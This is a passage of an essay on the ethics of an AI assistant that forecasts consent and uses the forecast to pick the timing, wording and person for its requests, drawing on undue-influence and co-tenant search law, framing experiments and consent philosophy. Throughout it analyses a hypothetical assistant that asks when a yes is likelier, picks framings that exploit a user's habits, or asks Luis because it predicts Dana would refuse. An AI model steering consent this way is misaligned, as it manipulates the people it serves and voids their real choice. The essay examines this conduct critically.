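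Reflection is therefore more useful for deciding when to ask Dana than for overruling her answer. An assistant could rightly wait until she was rested and had time to read, even if it expected her to refuse. Selective solicitation instead picks the moment by the expected answer. Both policies would sometimes have the assistant ask on the same Sunday morning, but only the first would have it ask when a rested Dana was likely to say no.

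Dana could also settle the conflict herself. Read and van Leeuwen contrast the empathy gap with the case of Ulysses, who knew the Sirens would change his preferences and wanted to impose his present ones on his later self. If Dana says, "I know I'll get cold feet next week, and I want you to go ahead anyway," her standing permission is meant to override her later reluctance. But she can say that only if she foresees the reluctance. People in a hot state tend to overestimate how stable their current preferences are, so if Dana agrees on a favourable evening, she is more likely to think she has finally made up her mind, even though the assistant predicts that she would agree at only one moment in ten.

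### Undue influence

Contract law has long dealt with badly timed requests, mostly as undue influence. A leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). Police arrested Donald Odorizzi, a schoolteacher, on charges of homosexual activity, then a crime in California. The next day, when he had not slept for 40 hours, the district superintendent and his school's principal came to his apartment. By his account, they told him that they wanted to help, that he had no time to consult a lawyer, and that the district would dismiss him and publicise the arrest unless he resigned at once. He signed a resignation, then tried to withdraw it after a court dismissed the charges.

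The appeal court found no adequate claim of duress, fraud or mistake, partly because the threat to begin dismissal proceedings was lawful and both sides knew the material facts. But it allowed a claim of undue influence, which it described as "persuasion which overcomes the will without convincing the judgment". It ruled only that the plaintiff's allegations would be enough if he proved them.

Undue influence in this sense has two elements, a person who is unduly susceptible and another who applies excessive pressure. The susceptibility can be temporary and come from exhaustion or grief. The court listed seven signs of excessive pressure and said that several of them together may be enough to show it. The assistant that asked Dana one polite question compares with these signs as follows.

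| Sign of overpersuasion | Dana's assistant |
|---|---|
| Discussion at an unusual or inappropriate time | Yes in the week of the funeral; an ordinary evening would look normal |
| Completion in an unusual place | No, she answers at home on her own phone |
| Insistent demand to finish at once | No |
| Extreme emphasis on the consequences of delay | No |
| Several persuaders against one person | No |
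| No third-party advisers present | Possibly, if she tends to agree when Luis is out |
| Statements that there is no time to consult advisers | No |

Selective solicitation excludes pressure by definition, so it lacks the signs that depend on insistence or urgency. It can show only the two signs that depend on when the question is asked. Nobody has to intend for advisers to be absent. If Dana says yes more often when Luis is away, a forecaster will learn to ask when Luis is away.

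In the court's example of acceptable conduct, the superintendent waits a day or two, calls Odorizzi to his office during business hours, explains the options, and lets him take advice and answer the next day. The assistant's manner is like that of this hypothetical superintendent, but its timing may be more like that of the real one. It is uncertain whether timing alone would be enough for undue influence. The court said that ordinary force applied to a weakened person is as unbalanced as extraordinary force applied to a normal one, which suggests that a mild approach to a grieving Dana could qualify. But a single question with no attempt at persuasion may not count as force.

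An older case that the court quotes, *Moore v. Moore*, comes closer. Four relatives of a man who had been shot dead persuaded his pregnant widow to sign over her share of his estate a day or two after she buried him. The signing could have waited for weeks. The only reason the judges could find for the haste was that the relatives thought she would be more likely to comply then than later. The judges inferred that "the time was selected with reference to just that condition of mind", and called this taking an unfair advantage of her weakness.

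A judge would have less to infer about Dana's assistant, because a log of its forecasts would show that it asked when it did because a yes was likelier. The judges in *Moore* objected to that motive, which every selective asker has, but they objected to it in combination with the widow's weakness. On a Wednesday when Dana is merely undecided, that weakness is missing, and *Odorizzi* suggests that the law would hold her to her answer. The court's example is a woman who buys a dress on impulse after a saleswoman has used "all her wiles". She can't return it just because her best friend finds it unfashionable, since people must live with the risks of managing their own affairs. That reasoning fits Dana less well, because she didn't choose when to be asked, while the woman at least chose which day to go shopping.

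## Choosing the wording

An asker that can't wait for a better moment can still choose its words. Psychologists have mostly studied this choice through framing effects, in which people answer differently when someone describes the same options in different but equivalent words. The two earlier descriptions of Dana's plan, "put idle savings to work" and "move savings to where they can lose value", are not equivalent, because each mentions a fact that the other leaves out. An equivalent pair would be "in nine years out of ten you'd end up with at least what you put in" and "in one year out of ten you'd end up with less than you put in", since each implies the other. If Dana would agree on hearing the first and refuse on hearing the second, she is subject to a framing effect.

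### The surgery case

In the standard example, a doctor can say that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate, and more patients agree to it on hearing the first. McNeil, Pauker and Sox tested something close to this in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), with 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. They asked everyone to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some people read how many patients in 100 would survive, and others read how many would die. Surgery saved more lives over five years, but 10 in 100 surgery patients died during treatment, compared with none for radiation.

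Overall, 75% chose surgery when they read the survival figures and 58% when they read the mortality figures, according to *Numbers do not add up!* (Macchi and Zulato, 2021). The wording also affected the physicians' choices. McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between two treatments, but the consent literature usually describes the result as a yes or no to one operation.

Macchi and Zulato doubt that the two versions gave people the same information. In the mortality version, of 100 people having surgery, 10 would die during treatment, 32 would have died by one year and 66 by five years. Each figure includes the one before it, but a reader who adds them up gets 108 deaths among 100 patients. When Macchi and Zulato gave the original wording to students, 64% chose surgery after reading the survival version and 22% after the mortality version. They then reworded the figures so that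 readers didn't have to work out the overlap ("22 more will have died by one year"), and the shares became 73% and 71%. In a further experiment, about half the people who read the original mortality figures said the numbers were wrong.

That accounts for much of the best-known framing effect in medicine, but it can't explain why a bare "90% survive" beats a bare "10% die", where there is nothing to add up. Yeo, in *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, draws on evidence that the two phrases may imply different limits. For example, a patient who hears "90% survive" as "at least 90% survive" and "10% die" as "at least 10% die" would be right to find the first more encouraging.

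Listeners may also draw inferences from a speaker's wording. *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) builds on earlier findings that speakers choose between equivalent frames partly based on a reference point, and that listeners infer that reference point accurately. For example, someone who calls a glass half empty has usually seen it fuller. Similarly, a patient who hears a surgeon talk about survival may infer that the odds are better than usual for such operations.

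An asker that chooses its wording by predicting what will get a yes can mislead people without saying anything false. If Dana's assistant describes a plan with the phrase "nine years out of ten" because Dana tends to agree when she hears about gains, its choice is based on her habits and gives her no information about the plan. She may still take the wording as a sign that the plan is safer than most, as she reasonably would with a human adviser. A rule against falsehood therefore has to cover what a request implies as well as what it states.

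A forecaster trained on yeses and noes cannot distinguish an informed yes from a misled one, or a weak moment from a clear one. Trained on the answers of McNeil's respondents, it would have learned to use survival figures when recommending surgery, and it would have scored this as a success whether people were responding to the word "survive" or miscalculating.

### How far a nudge moves people

Framing is one part of choice architecture, the way options are presented to people, which also includes defaults, order and timing. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" for any feature of choice architecture that predictably changes people's choices without removing options or changing incentives much. For example, a cafeteria can nudge customers by putting fruit at eye level, but charging more for crisps isn't a nudge because it changes their incentives. By this definition,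 a well-chosen phrase is a nudge.

Nudges appear to have larger effects in journals than in practice. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared trials in academic journals with all 126 randomised trials that two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States had run for government, covering 23 million people. The average nudge raised take-up of whatever the trial promoted by 8.7 percentage points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the nudge units. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which is worse among small trials because they usually need a lucky result to look publishable. In the working-paper version, they also asked people to predict the nudge units' results. Most overestimated them, but people who ran nudges for a living were almost exactly right on average. An asker with long experience could therefore probably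 predict how much a wording will help across a large group.

A similar dispute followed a meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues. According to *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, they pooled over 200 studies and concluded that nudging works across many kinds of behaviour. They estimated the average effect at 0.43 standard deviations. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data with a method that estimates how many unsuccessful studies are missing, and got 0.04. They got zero for nudges that work through information, the kind closest to wording.

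Maier and colleagues' title sounds stronger than their overall result, which favours neither an effect nor its absence. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average rose to 0.11, with weak evidence that it was real. Effects varied between studies in every area except finance, so some nudges may work well even if the average one does not. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) reaches a compatible view from the same meta-analysis. Together with the nudge units' 1.4 points, this evidence suggests that most nudges have a small effect. The finance exception is bad news for Dana's assistant, because the evidence against an average effect is also strongest there.

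Wording has had larger effects in studies that asked people to agree to something unfamiliar. *Education and Message Framing Increase Willingness to Undergo Research Lumbar Puncture* reports a randomised trial in which people read educational material about lumbar puncture, a procedure that draws fluid from the spine. The researchers then asked participants for permission to contact them about studies involving the procedure. Of those whose material stressed gains, 49% changed their answer to yes, compared with 37% of those whose material stressed losses.

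Inarimori and Maeda (2026), in *Influence of selective phrasing on consent to DNAR*, asked Japanese participants to imagine a doctor discussing whether to forgo resuscitation if their comatose mother's heart stopped. When the doctor said that resuscitation might prolong her life slightly, 53% agreed to forgo it. When the doctor said that it might make her suffer more, 79% agreed. The two statements give different facts, so the 26-point difference isn't strictly a framing effect, but an asker can still use it by choosing which true statement to make. Elbitar and colleagues' explanations for app permissions also worked partly by giving people new information.

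### What a personal forecast adds

These trials compare giving everybody one wording with giving everybody another. An asker with forecasts can instead give each person the wording that works on her, and we can learn little from an average effect about how much that would achieve.

Suppose each person in the lumbar puncture trial had a settled answer to each wording. Let *b* be the share who would agree to both, *g* the share who would agree only to the gain wording, and *l* the share who would agree only to the loss wording. The trial gives:

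*b* + *g* = 49% and *b* + *l* = 37%

So *g* exceeds *l* by 12 points, but the trial doesn't determine *l*. If *l* is zero, the gain wording is at least as good for everyone, and a personal forecast adds nothing. If *l* is 37%, then *b* is zero, *g* is 49%, and a perfect forecaster would get a yes from 86% of people. In general, the forecaster's advantage over the better single wording is the smaller of *g* and *l*, and a trial that shows each person only one wording can't measure that.

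Tailoring the wording to each person may have offered little benefit here. The researchers grouped people by how willing they had been beforehand and found no evidence that the effect of the wording differed between groups. The estimates favoured the gain wording in every group, so an asker that knew only a person's earlier willingness would have used that wording every time, and would have needed other information about the person to do better.

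Maier and colleagues found variation between studies, which also doesn't settle whether a wording affects people within a study differently. A wording could have no average effect in any study and still make half the people in each more likely to say yes and the other half less likely.

Suppose that of 100 people, 30 would agree to either wording, 15 only to the gain wording, 10 only to the loss wording, and 45 to neither. In a trial, the gain wording would have a modest advantage of five percentage points. The table shows the results of different ways of choosing the wording.

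| How the asker chooses the wording | Yeses | Yeses that the other wording would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording for everyone | 45 | 15 (33%) |
| Loss wording for everyone | 40 | 10 (25%) |
| Coin toss for each person | 42.5 on average | 12.5 (29%) |
| Personal forecast, right four times in five | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Perfect personal forecast | 55 | 25 (45%) |

Choosing the wording with a perfect forecast produces ten more yeses than the better single wording, twice the effect that the trial would show. All ten come from people who would have refused the gain wording. Nobody becomes more willing to agree under both wordings, so the share of yeses that depend on the wording rises as the forecaster improves.

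### Hanna's argument

Whether that last column matters depends on whether a yes counts when the person would have refused an equivalent wording. The philosopher Jason Hanna argued in 2011 that such a yes does not count. His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Someone who consents to an act under an adequate description of it thereby gives up her right against it.
2. Someone who is disposed to refuse the act under an adequate description keeps her right.
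3. "90% survive" and "10% die" are both adequate descriptions of the same operation.
4. Some patients would agree on hearing one and refuse on hearing the other.
5. For these patients, there is as much reason to say that they have given up the right as that they have kept it, so their actual yes cannot settle whether the surgeon may operate.

Hanna adds that the phrasing of a question seems far too trivial to decide whether an act is permissible. He also suggests, more tentatively, that if framing effects are common and unavoidable, consent may not have the power to waive rights that people attribute to it.

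The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which is the one to doubt. The premise is appealing because of cases where the patient lacks information. If a patient agrees to an operation but would refuse on learning that it might paralyse her, her consent was too poorly informed. Hanna extends this to descriptions that are equally informative. But the refusal in the paralysis case matters because it is what the patient would say if she knew more, and a patient who hears "10% die" doesn't know more than one who hears "90% survive". Hanna replies, correctly, that the quantity of information isn't all that matters to a choice, but this doesn't show that a refusal under the other wording should have as much authority as the yes the patient gave.

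Gelinas (2015), in *Frames, Choice-Reversal, and Consent*, rejects the argument on similar grounds. He accepts that consent waives rights, but denies that being prone to reverse one's choice is enough to invalidate an actual yes. There must be some other problem, such as coercion, manipulation or a failure to understand. Gelinas also questions the third premise. If negative wordings regularly cause small failures of understanding, and the person asking knows it, then the mortality wording may not be an adequate description. Macchi and Zulato's students, who added up 108 deaths, seem to show such a failure of understanding.

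On Hanna's view, the 25 wording-dependent yeses that the perfect forecaster obtains are worthless, but so are the 15 obtained with a single gain wording, so the forecast isn't the problem. It does let the asker find more of the people whose consent Hanna already distrusts, and it gives the asker a record of who they are. On Gelinas's view, those yeses are valid unless the chosen wording worked by confusing people, which an asker that optimises for agreement has no reason to check.

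### Consent as good as informed consent

Shlomo Cohen, a bioethicist, argued in 2013 that doctors may nudge patients towards beneficial treatment and still obtain informed consent. He relied partly on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's view that informed consent exists to prevent coercion and deception, since a doctor who quotes the survival rate neither coerces nor deceives the patient. He also argued that the preference a patient expresses after a nudge is her actual preference, while the refusal she would have given to another wording is hypothetical and so doesn't count as an answer about consent.

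Chwang replies in *Consent's Been Framed* that both arguments would excuse too much. Someone can exploit a drunk person's agreeableness without coercing or deceiving her, but her consent is still invalid. A patient who agrees without knowing the risks also gives actual consent, and the refusal she would give if informed is only hypothetical, but medical ethicists don't consider her consent valid.

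Chwang's own position is that framing invalidates consent where ignorance would. A person can validly buy a bicycle without knowing how often cyclists suffer serious injuries. She can also validly buy it on hearing that 90% of its riders are satisfied, even if "10% are dissatisfied" would have put her off. Valid consent to surgery requires more, and Chwang suggests two reasons for the difference: the stakes are usually higher, and doctors know far more than patients can easily find out. Chwang argues that these reasons apply equally to framing, because a patient who can't reason consistently about her options is also less likely to choose autonomously.

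Someone might object that the word "mortality" changes the patient's values, in which case she is consistent each time. Chwang answers that it is irrational to change one's values because of a word one has just heard. That seems too quick when the word draws attention to something she cares about. Being reminded of the risk of death may bring out a fear that the other wording had let her ignore, without distorting her values.

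Chwang disagrees with Hanna about the remedy. Just as doctors address ignorance by informing the patient, they can address framing by removing its effect, so that she would give the same answer whatever the wording. They might explain the effect to her or ask her to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option, which eliminated the effect in one study that Chwang cites. Doctors can't remove every bias, but they can't remove all ignorance either, and they make do with telling patients the important facts.

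Dana's case resembles surgery more than a bicycle purchase. The stakes are a couple's savings, and the assistant knows more about both the investment and Dana's habits than she could easily learn. On Chwang's view, her yes is therefore invalid if it depends on the wording, unless the assistant has tried to remove that dependence. A personal forecaster instead exploits the dependence, because its entire advantage over a single wording comes from people whose answers vary with the wording. But unlike a doctor, it also has a decent estimate of how Dana would answer each wording. If the assistant used the wording she was least likely to accept and she still said yes, it would have good reason to think she would accept the plan in any wording.

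### Actual choices and trivial reasons

Director (2024), in *Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent*, thinks that Hanna and Chwang both ask too much of consent. People often agree to things for trivial reasons, such as accepting an invitation because they happen to be cheerful or going home with someone because of their cologne. If a customer orders the salad special but would have ordered the steak had the waiter mentioned it, the waiter should still bring the salad. Hanna could restrict his principle to influences that *ought* to be irrelevant to a decision, but Director replies that this would make irrational consent invalid, and that competent adults have a right to run their lives irrationally.

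The salad example works because the choice matters little and commits the customer to only one meal. But Director applies the point to large decisions too, including buying a house. A defender of Chwang could reply that the law of informed consent already treats some decisions more strictly than others without becoming paternalist. A patient who has heard all the risks can still refuse surgery for a silly reason, and she would be just as free to do so if the doctor were also asked to help her see past the wording.

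Director also denies that doctors must tell patients about framing, arguing that knowing about the effect doesn't remove it, so this information is no more relevant to consent than the number of the operating room. *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* offers some support for the idea that nudges work even when disclosed. It reports that defaults still influenced people who had agreed to be nudged this way.

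But the assistant could tell Dana something more specific than that framing effects exist. It could say, "I described the plan this way because you are more likely to agree when I do." She might then ask for the other description, or stop treating the assistant's choice of words as a sign that the plan is safe. By Director's own test, this information is relevant because it could change her decision. Director does accept that doctors should disclose framing if it turns out that patients would lose trust on discovering it, and cites an interview study with 21 participants. They generally approved of well-meant nudges, but some said they would dislike finding out afterwards that they had been led.

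### The crowded subway

Director also argues that framing can be justified even if it is manipulative and manipulation is always at least somewhat wrong. A doctor has to describe the operation somehow, and any description will push the patient towards or away from it. If two wordings manipulate her equally, the wrong of manipulating her is no reason to prefer either, so the doctor should use the one that serves her interests. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* summarises a related argument from Thaler and Sunstein, that someone must decide how to frame options because nobody can avoid framing them.

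Robert Noggle gives a counterexample to arguments of this kind in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Ethics of Manipulation*, and Director uses a slightly modified version. Jones is on his way to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. He takes advantage of the crowding to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse bumping the rival out of the car.

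Director replies that if Jones must bump into someone, he should do it harmlessly or in a way that helps, so the example shows only that people shouldn't nudge others into harm. This accounts for a doctor who steers a patient towards the treatment that will keep her alive, but it leaves out part of what Jones did wrong. Suppose he uses the crowding to edge a stranger away from a seat he wants, and the stranger, who is getting off at the next stop, is unharmed. Jones has still used the crowding as cover for a push he chose to make.

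Dana's assistant has to use some wording, but it doesn't have to choose by forecasting which wording will get her to agree. It could use the same words for every customer, toss a coin, use the wording people understand best in tests, or let Dana say how she likes to hear about risk. The wrong that Director says cancels out is equally present in the gain wording and the loss wording, but not in every method of choosing between them, since only forecasting uses the effect of the words to get her to agree.

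A bank that uses one wording for everyone can still be aiming for agreement, if it tested twenty phrasings and kept the one that got the most yeses from customers overall. Choosing the wording at random avoids this, but the framing still affects the answers, so people agree or refuse partly by luck. Choosing the wording that people understand best seems better than either. It gives the asker a reason for the wording that doesn't depend on the answer, and Macchi and Zulato's clearer figures show that it can sometimes remove the framing effect as well.

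Director's doctor can also judge better than Dana's assistant which way to push. Director defines the patient's good as the option that best achieves what she wants. A lung cancer patient typically wants to live, whichever wording she hears, so a doctor can use that goal to decide how to describe the operation. Dana wants her savings both to grow and to be safe, and the wording changes which of these matters more to her at the time. An assistant that claimed to be framing the plan towards what she wants would have to answer, on her behalf, the question it is asking her.

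### Showing both wordings

The bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp proposed giving people both descriptions to remedy this, but Chwang and Director doubt that it works. Patients may hold on to whichever figure they hear first, so "90% survival, 10% mortality" may get a different answer from "10% mortality, 90% survival", and the framing effect becomes an order effect. Chwang doesn't think a picture would be neutral either. A pie chart with deaths in red may get a different answer from one with deaths in blue, and nothing shows which answer reflects what the patient really wants.

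In Inarimori and Maeda's second experiment, the imaginary doctor mentioned both the extra suffering and the slightly longer life, and only the order varied. Agreement to forgo resuscitation was 76% when the suffering came last and 73% when the longer life did. With 332 people, the experiment can't rule out an order effect of up to about 13 points, so it doesn't refute Chwang and Director. But it suggests that an asker who must mention both facts has much less to gain by choosing words than one who may mention only one, a choice that had moved agreement by 26 points.

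The share who agreed after hearing the full description was close to the 79% among people told only about suffering, and far from the 53% among people told only about longer life. If the full description is the fairest, the doctor who mentioned only suffering got about the right number of yeses, and the doctor who mentioned only longer life got too many refusals. Inarimori and Maeda argue that leaving out the benefit could still make the consent invalid, because the family could reasonably expect to hear about it.

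Chwang reasonably doubts whether showing both wordings reveals a person's real preference, and Dana may not have a settled one. Showing both is still useful because it limits what the assistant can do with its forecast. But this protection depends on who chooses the pair. Risk can be described as a yearly chance of loss, the worst year in the last thirty, or a sum in euros. An assistant that can write hundreds of fair-looking pairs could show Dana the one most likely to get her to agree.

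## Choosing the person

An assistant that can choose whom to ask may get permission from someone other than Dana. How much that matters depends on what the other person has authority over.

Dana and Luis share authority over one pool of savings. If the account's terms let either owner authorise the assistant, Luis can give permission for Dana's money as well as his own. By contrast, when a bank's assistant asks a thousand customers whether it may invest their separate savings, each customer's permission covers only her own money. The assistant can therefore choose the customers it expects to agree without getting around anybody's refusal.

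### When one yes is enough

So far, Luis has gone along with whatever Dana decides. Suppose instead that he would agree to the plan at 40% of moments, independently of Dana, who would still agree at 10%. If both owners had to agree, the plan could go ahead at 4% of moments. If either owner's yes is enough, it could go ahead at 46% of moments (1 − 0.9 × 0.6), because an assistant that predicts both owners perfectly will ask one who would agree.

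The advantage grows with the number of people who can give permission. If each of ten team members would independently agree at one moment in ten, at least one is willing at 65% of moments (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The assistant can therefore usually get a yes without waiting, even though each member would refuse 90% of the time.

Luis's yes may not settle the matter for Dana. On Healey's account, consent cancels a duty owed to the person who gives it, so Luis can release the assistant from its duty to Dana only if she has given him that power. Opening an account on which either owner may act seems to give it to him, and in doing so she accepts some risk that he will agree to things she dislikes. But she may not have accepted the further risk that an outsider will study them both and ask whichever is more likely to say yes. In cases about police searches of shared homes, American judges have argued about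 how much risk of this kind people accept.

### The objector at the door

Police in the United States normally need a warrant to search a home unless an occupant consents. In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), the Supreme Court held that one occupant's consent is valid against another who is absent. In *Georgia v. Randolph* (2006), the occupant who objected was present. Janet Randolph told officers that her husband Scott used cocaine and that there was evidence of it in the house. A sergeant asked Scott for permission to search, and he flatly refused. The sergeant then asked Janet, who agreed and led him to a bedroom, where he found a piece of drinking straw with a powdery residue. The Court ruled 5–3 that the search was unreasonable as to Scott.

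The majority reasoned from what housemates expect of one another. They understand that any of them may let in a visitor the others can't stand while the others are out. But no sensible visitor would walk in on one housemate's invitation while another stood at the door saying "stay out". The ruling that the search was invalid "as to him" also fits Healey's account, since Janet, by saying yes, gave up only her own objection. Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, wrote that if the search was reasonable as to Janet, it wasn't clear why prosecutors couldn't use against Scott what the police saw in plain view.

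The rule doesn't protect occupants who are nearby but aren't asked. Matlock was sitting in a police car near the house when officers got permission from the woman he lived with. In a later case, *Illinois v. Rodriguez*, the suspect was asleep in the apartment. The majority in *Randolph* left both decisions standing and conceded that it was drawing a fine line, under which a potential objector who is nearby but not invited to take part "loses out".

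The Court gave two reasons for not making the police look for occupants who might object to a search. First, every case would turn into a dispute about how hard the officers had looked. Second, the Court saw no ready reason to think that inviting a refusal would change many outcomes. Many suspects consent when the police ask, so nobody could assume that an absent occupant would refuse.

Neither of the Court's reasons applies to Dana's assistant. It can message Dana as easily as Luis. The second reason depends on the police not knowing what the absent occupant would say, but the assistant has a forecast of Dana's answer. If it predicts that she is likely to refuse, asking her would very probably change the outcome, which is why it asked Luis instead.

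Roberts thought the police sometimes do know that an occupant would object. Officers could certainly have assumed, he wrote, that Matlock would object if they consulted him in the squad car. He complained that the majority's rule protected "the good luck of a co-owner who just happens to be present" when the police arrive. He concluded that one occupant's consent should always be enough, because people who share a home accept the risk that the others will open it. Justice Breyer, who voted with the majority, said he would choose that rule if the only alternative were a rule that one occupant's consent is never enough.

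The outcome in Roberts's example no longer depends on luck if the asker chooses when to call. Suppose Dana is alone at home on half of all evenings and Luis on the other half. A caller who comes on a random evening meets Dana half the time, while one who waits until she has gone out never meets her. Accepting the risk of ordinary callers therefore commits her to much less than accepting the risk of a caller who knows the household's habits.

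The majority's rule for people nearby holds only if there is no evidence that the police removed a potential objector "for the sake of avoiding a possible objection". Officers who waited down the street until the husband left for work would avoid his objection without removing him. The opinion doesn't address this case, but the search would probably stand, since the police have no duty under the opinion to seek out objectors. A selective asker does the same thing as these officers when it waits for Dana to be out and then asks Luis.

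### After the objector has gone

Eight years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fernandez v. California* (2014) narrowed the protection further. Los Angeles officers were looking for a robbery suspect when they heard screams from an apartment. Roxanne Rojas answered the door with a baby in her arms, a bump on her nose and fresh blood on her shirt. Walter Fernandez then appeared and told the officers they had no right to come in. They suspected him of beating Rojas, so they took him out of the apartment and arrested him. About an hour later, a detective came back, told Rojas about the arrest and asked her for permission to search. She agreed, aloud and in writing, and the search turned up ammunition and a sawed-off shotgun. The Court upheld the search six to three. According to SCOTUSblog's docket, Breyer, whose vote had been decisive in *Randolph*, joined the majority.

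Fernandez argued that he was absent only because the police had taken him away. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, answered that the officers had reasonable grounds for removing him, both to talk to Rojas away from his intimidating presence and to arrest him. He held that the passage in *Randolph* about removal does not mean that an improper motive can invalidate an objectively justified removal. A man whom the police have lawfully arrested therefore counts as absent, as he would if he had left for any other reason.

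This approach would be very lenient to an AI asker. An assistant that predicts Dana is unlikely to agree will nearly always have some respectable reason for asking Luis instead, such as his paying the bills or happening to be online. If a respectable reason is enough, the forecast has no effect on the assessment. The judges in *Moore v. Moore* did consider why the widow's relatives had chosen that day, but they were deciding a question of unfair advantage, whereas courts applying the Fourth Amendment, with few exceptions, judge officers by what they had grounds to do.

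Fernandez also argued that his refusal should have stayed in force until he withdrew it. The majority replied that a visitor is much more willing to accept an invitation when the person who objects is absent. It added that, under his rule, a husband who objected and then went to prison for 15 years could stop his wife from admitting the police a decade later. It would also be unclear how to register a lasting objection, whether a sign in front of the house would be enough, and which officers the objection would bind.

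Most of these problems would disappear for a household assistant, which can keep a dated record of Dana's refusal and check it before every request. The exception is deciding how long a refusal should last, which is as hard for software as for the police. Better records wouldn't answer the majority's other argument, that a lasting veto would let Fernandez control access to Rojas's own home, which would "show disrespect for her independence". Luis could say something similar. If the assistant must never act on his word without Dana's agreement, the more reluctant owner always wins, and Luis has little authority over his own savings. That is a real drawback, even if Dana is a much more sympathetic objector than Fernandez.

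Justice Ginsburg, dissenting in the same 2014 decision of the U.S. Supreme Court, wrote that the ruling gave the police "ready means to nullify a cotenant's objection". In her view, the officers could hardly have forgotten Fernandez's objection after an hour. People owe each other more than they can enforce in person, and the police, unlike ordinary visitors, can handcuff an objector and take him away. She added that the practical problems would disappear if officers got a warrant, as these officers easily could have. No judge can authorise an investment that Dana refuses, so her assistant has no equivalent of a warrant, and her only protection is a rule about whom it asks.

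*Fernandez* does not test the choice of person alone, because Rojas may also have been under pressure. She testified that an officer had told her the investigation would determine whether they took her children, and that she signed the form because she wanted it to end. The trial judge found her believable on some points and not on others. He agreed that she may have felt pressured but found no duress or coercion.

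Matasar (2015), in *The Finest of Fine Lines*, proposed a rule between the two positions. Once an occupant who is present has objected, the police may not ask another occupant for consent, but they may accept if she invites them in on her own initiative while the objector is away. Under this rule, Rojas could have called the police about the shotgun, but the detective could not have come back to ask for her permission. Matasar argues that the rule respects both the refusal and the other occupant's wish for help, and that it removes the incentive to take an objector away in order to ask someone more agreeable.

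Applied to the couple, the rule would let Luis tell the assistant to invest even after Dana had said no, but would stop the assistant from asking him. That seems a good place to draw the line, because an instruction that comes from Luis doesn't depend on whom the assistant chose to ask. But the rule applies only after somebody has objected. Scott Randolph refused because a sergeant asked him, and Fernandez because officers were at his door. An assistant that predicts Dana's refusal can go straight to Luis, and then there is no refusal for the rule to protect. *Randolph* has the same weakness, because it protects only an objection that somebody has actually made.

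### Asking people about their own affairs

None of this arises when each person controls only her own affairs. A customer who turns down the bank's plan keeps her savings where they are, whatever other customers say. Political campaigners have long chosen whom to ask by predicting who will agree. In *Prospecting for Participants* (1999), Brady, Schlozman and Verba used a survey of the American public to model this in two stages: recruiters look for people who are likely to become active, then try to get them to agree. They called the search "rational prospecting". Recruiters were more likely to succeed if they had information about their targets and leverage over them. Leverage often amounts to pressure, which selective solicitation excludes, but the information would be just as useful to someone who asks without pressure.

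Recruiters look for people who will be effective as well as willing. As a result, according to Brady and colleagues, they choose people whose characteristics are already overrepresented among participants. Recruitment therefore makes political participation more unequal, particularly in financial contributions. The recruits have no complaint about this, since they were asked and accepted, but people who would have taken part if asked lose out.

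Human recruiters aren't especially good at prospecting, though. *Paths of Recruitment* (Nall, Schneer and Carpenter, 2018) mapped the signatures from two petition drives, one against the Iraq War in Wisconsin in 2005–6 and one against slavery in New York City in 1839. Canvassers favoured people like themselves so strongly that they took geographically and politically inefficient routes. Democratic Audit's summary of the same research, *Canvassers tend to seek out people who are like themselves* (2017), adds that they left signatures uncollected in many strongly Democratic-leaning neighbourhoods. Canvassers do learn from experience, which Nall and colleagues say the older model of prospecting left out, but they rarely succeed and have little information.

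Canvassers guided only by the predicted chance of a yes would have gone to those neighbourhoods. Better forecasting might therefore widen participation, at least compared with letting canvassers stick to people like themselves. Whether it does depends on how finely the forecasts distinguish between people.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers in two groups of 500. In the keen group, 40% would let the assistant invest, and in the wary group, 10% would. So 250 customers would agree, and 50 of them (20%) are in the wary group. The bank has time to send at most 400 requests.

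| Whom the bank asks | Requests | Yeses | Acceptance rate | Share of yeses from the wary group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers at random | 400 | 100 | 25% | 20% |
| Only the keen group | 400 | 160 | 40% | 0% |
| Exactly those who would agree | 250 | 250 | 100% | 20% |

A crude forecast, based only on a customer's group, excludes all 50 wary customers who would have agreed. A perfect forecast includes them all, so the mix of people who agree is the same as if the bank had asked everyone. But the acceptance rate, which the crude forecast already inflated, rises to 100% and no longer shows how many customers are opposed. The bank can't get more than 250 yeses unless it also chooses when to ask.

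How much a distorted signal matters depends on what people use it for. People know that petition canvassers look for supporters, so they take 10,000 signatures to mean only that 10,000 people signed. A demonstration is harder to interpret. De Vydt and Walgrave (2023), in *Protest participation propensity cues and selective recruitment*, examine recruiters who act as rational prospectors and invite only people they believe are likely to join. They point out that protests send signals to decision-makers, so biased participation sends biased signals. A minister who sees a crowd of one kind of person may infer that other kinds of people are content, when they may not have been invited.

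The bank's acceptance rate could mislead a regulator in the same way. Each customer's yes would still permit the bank to invest that customer's money, but the yeses would not show that customers in general approve, or justify changing everyone's terms on that basis.

Permissions that look separate can also cover the same information. If Dana lets an assistant read her messages, it reads what Luis wrote to her. American search law allows this too. Roberts noted in *Randolph* that one party to a conversation may consent to government eavesdropping, and prosecutors may use what the other party said. An assistant trying to find out what a group of friends is planning therefore needs a yes from only one of them. With ten friends, each willing at one moment in ten, the odds are the same as for the team earlier.

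### Picking out the vulnerable

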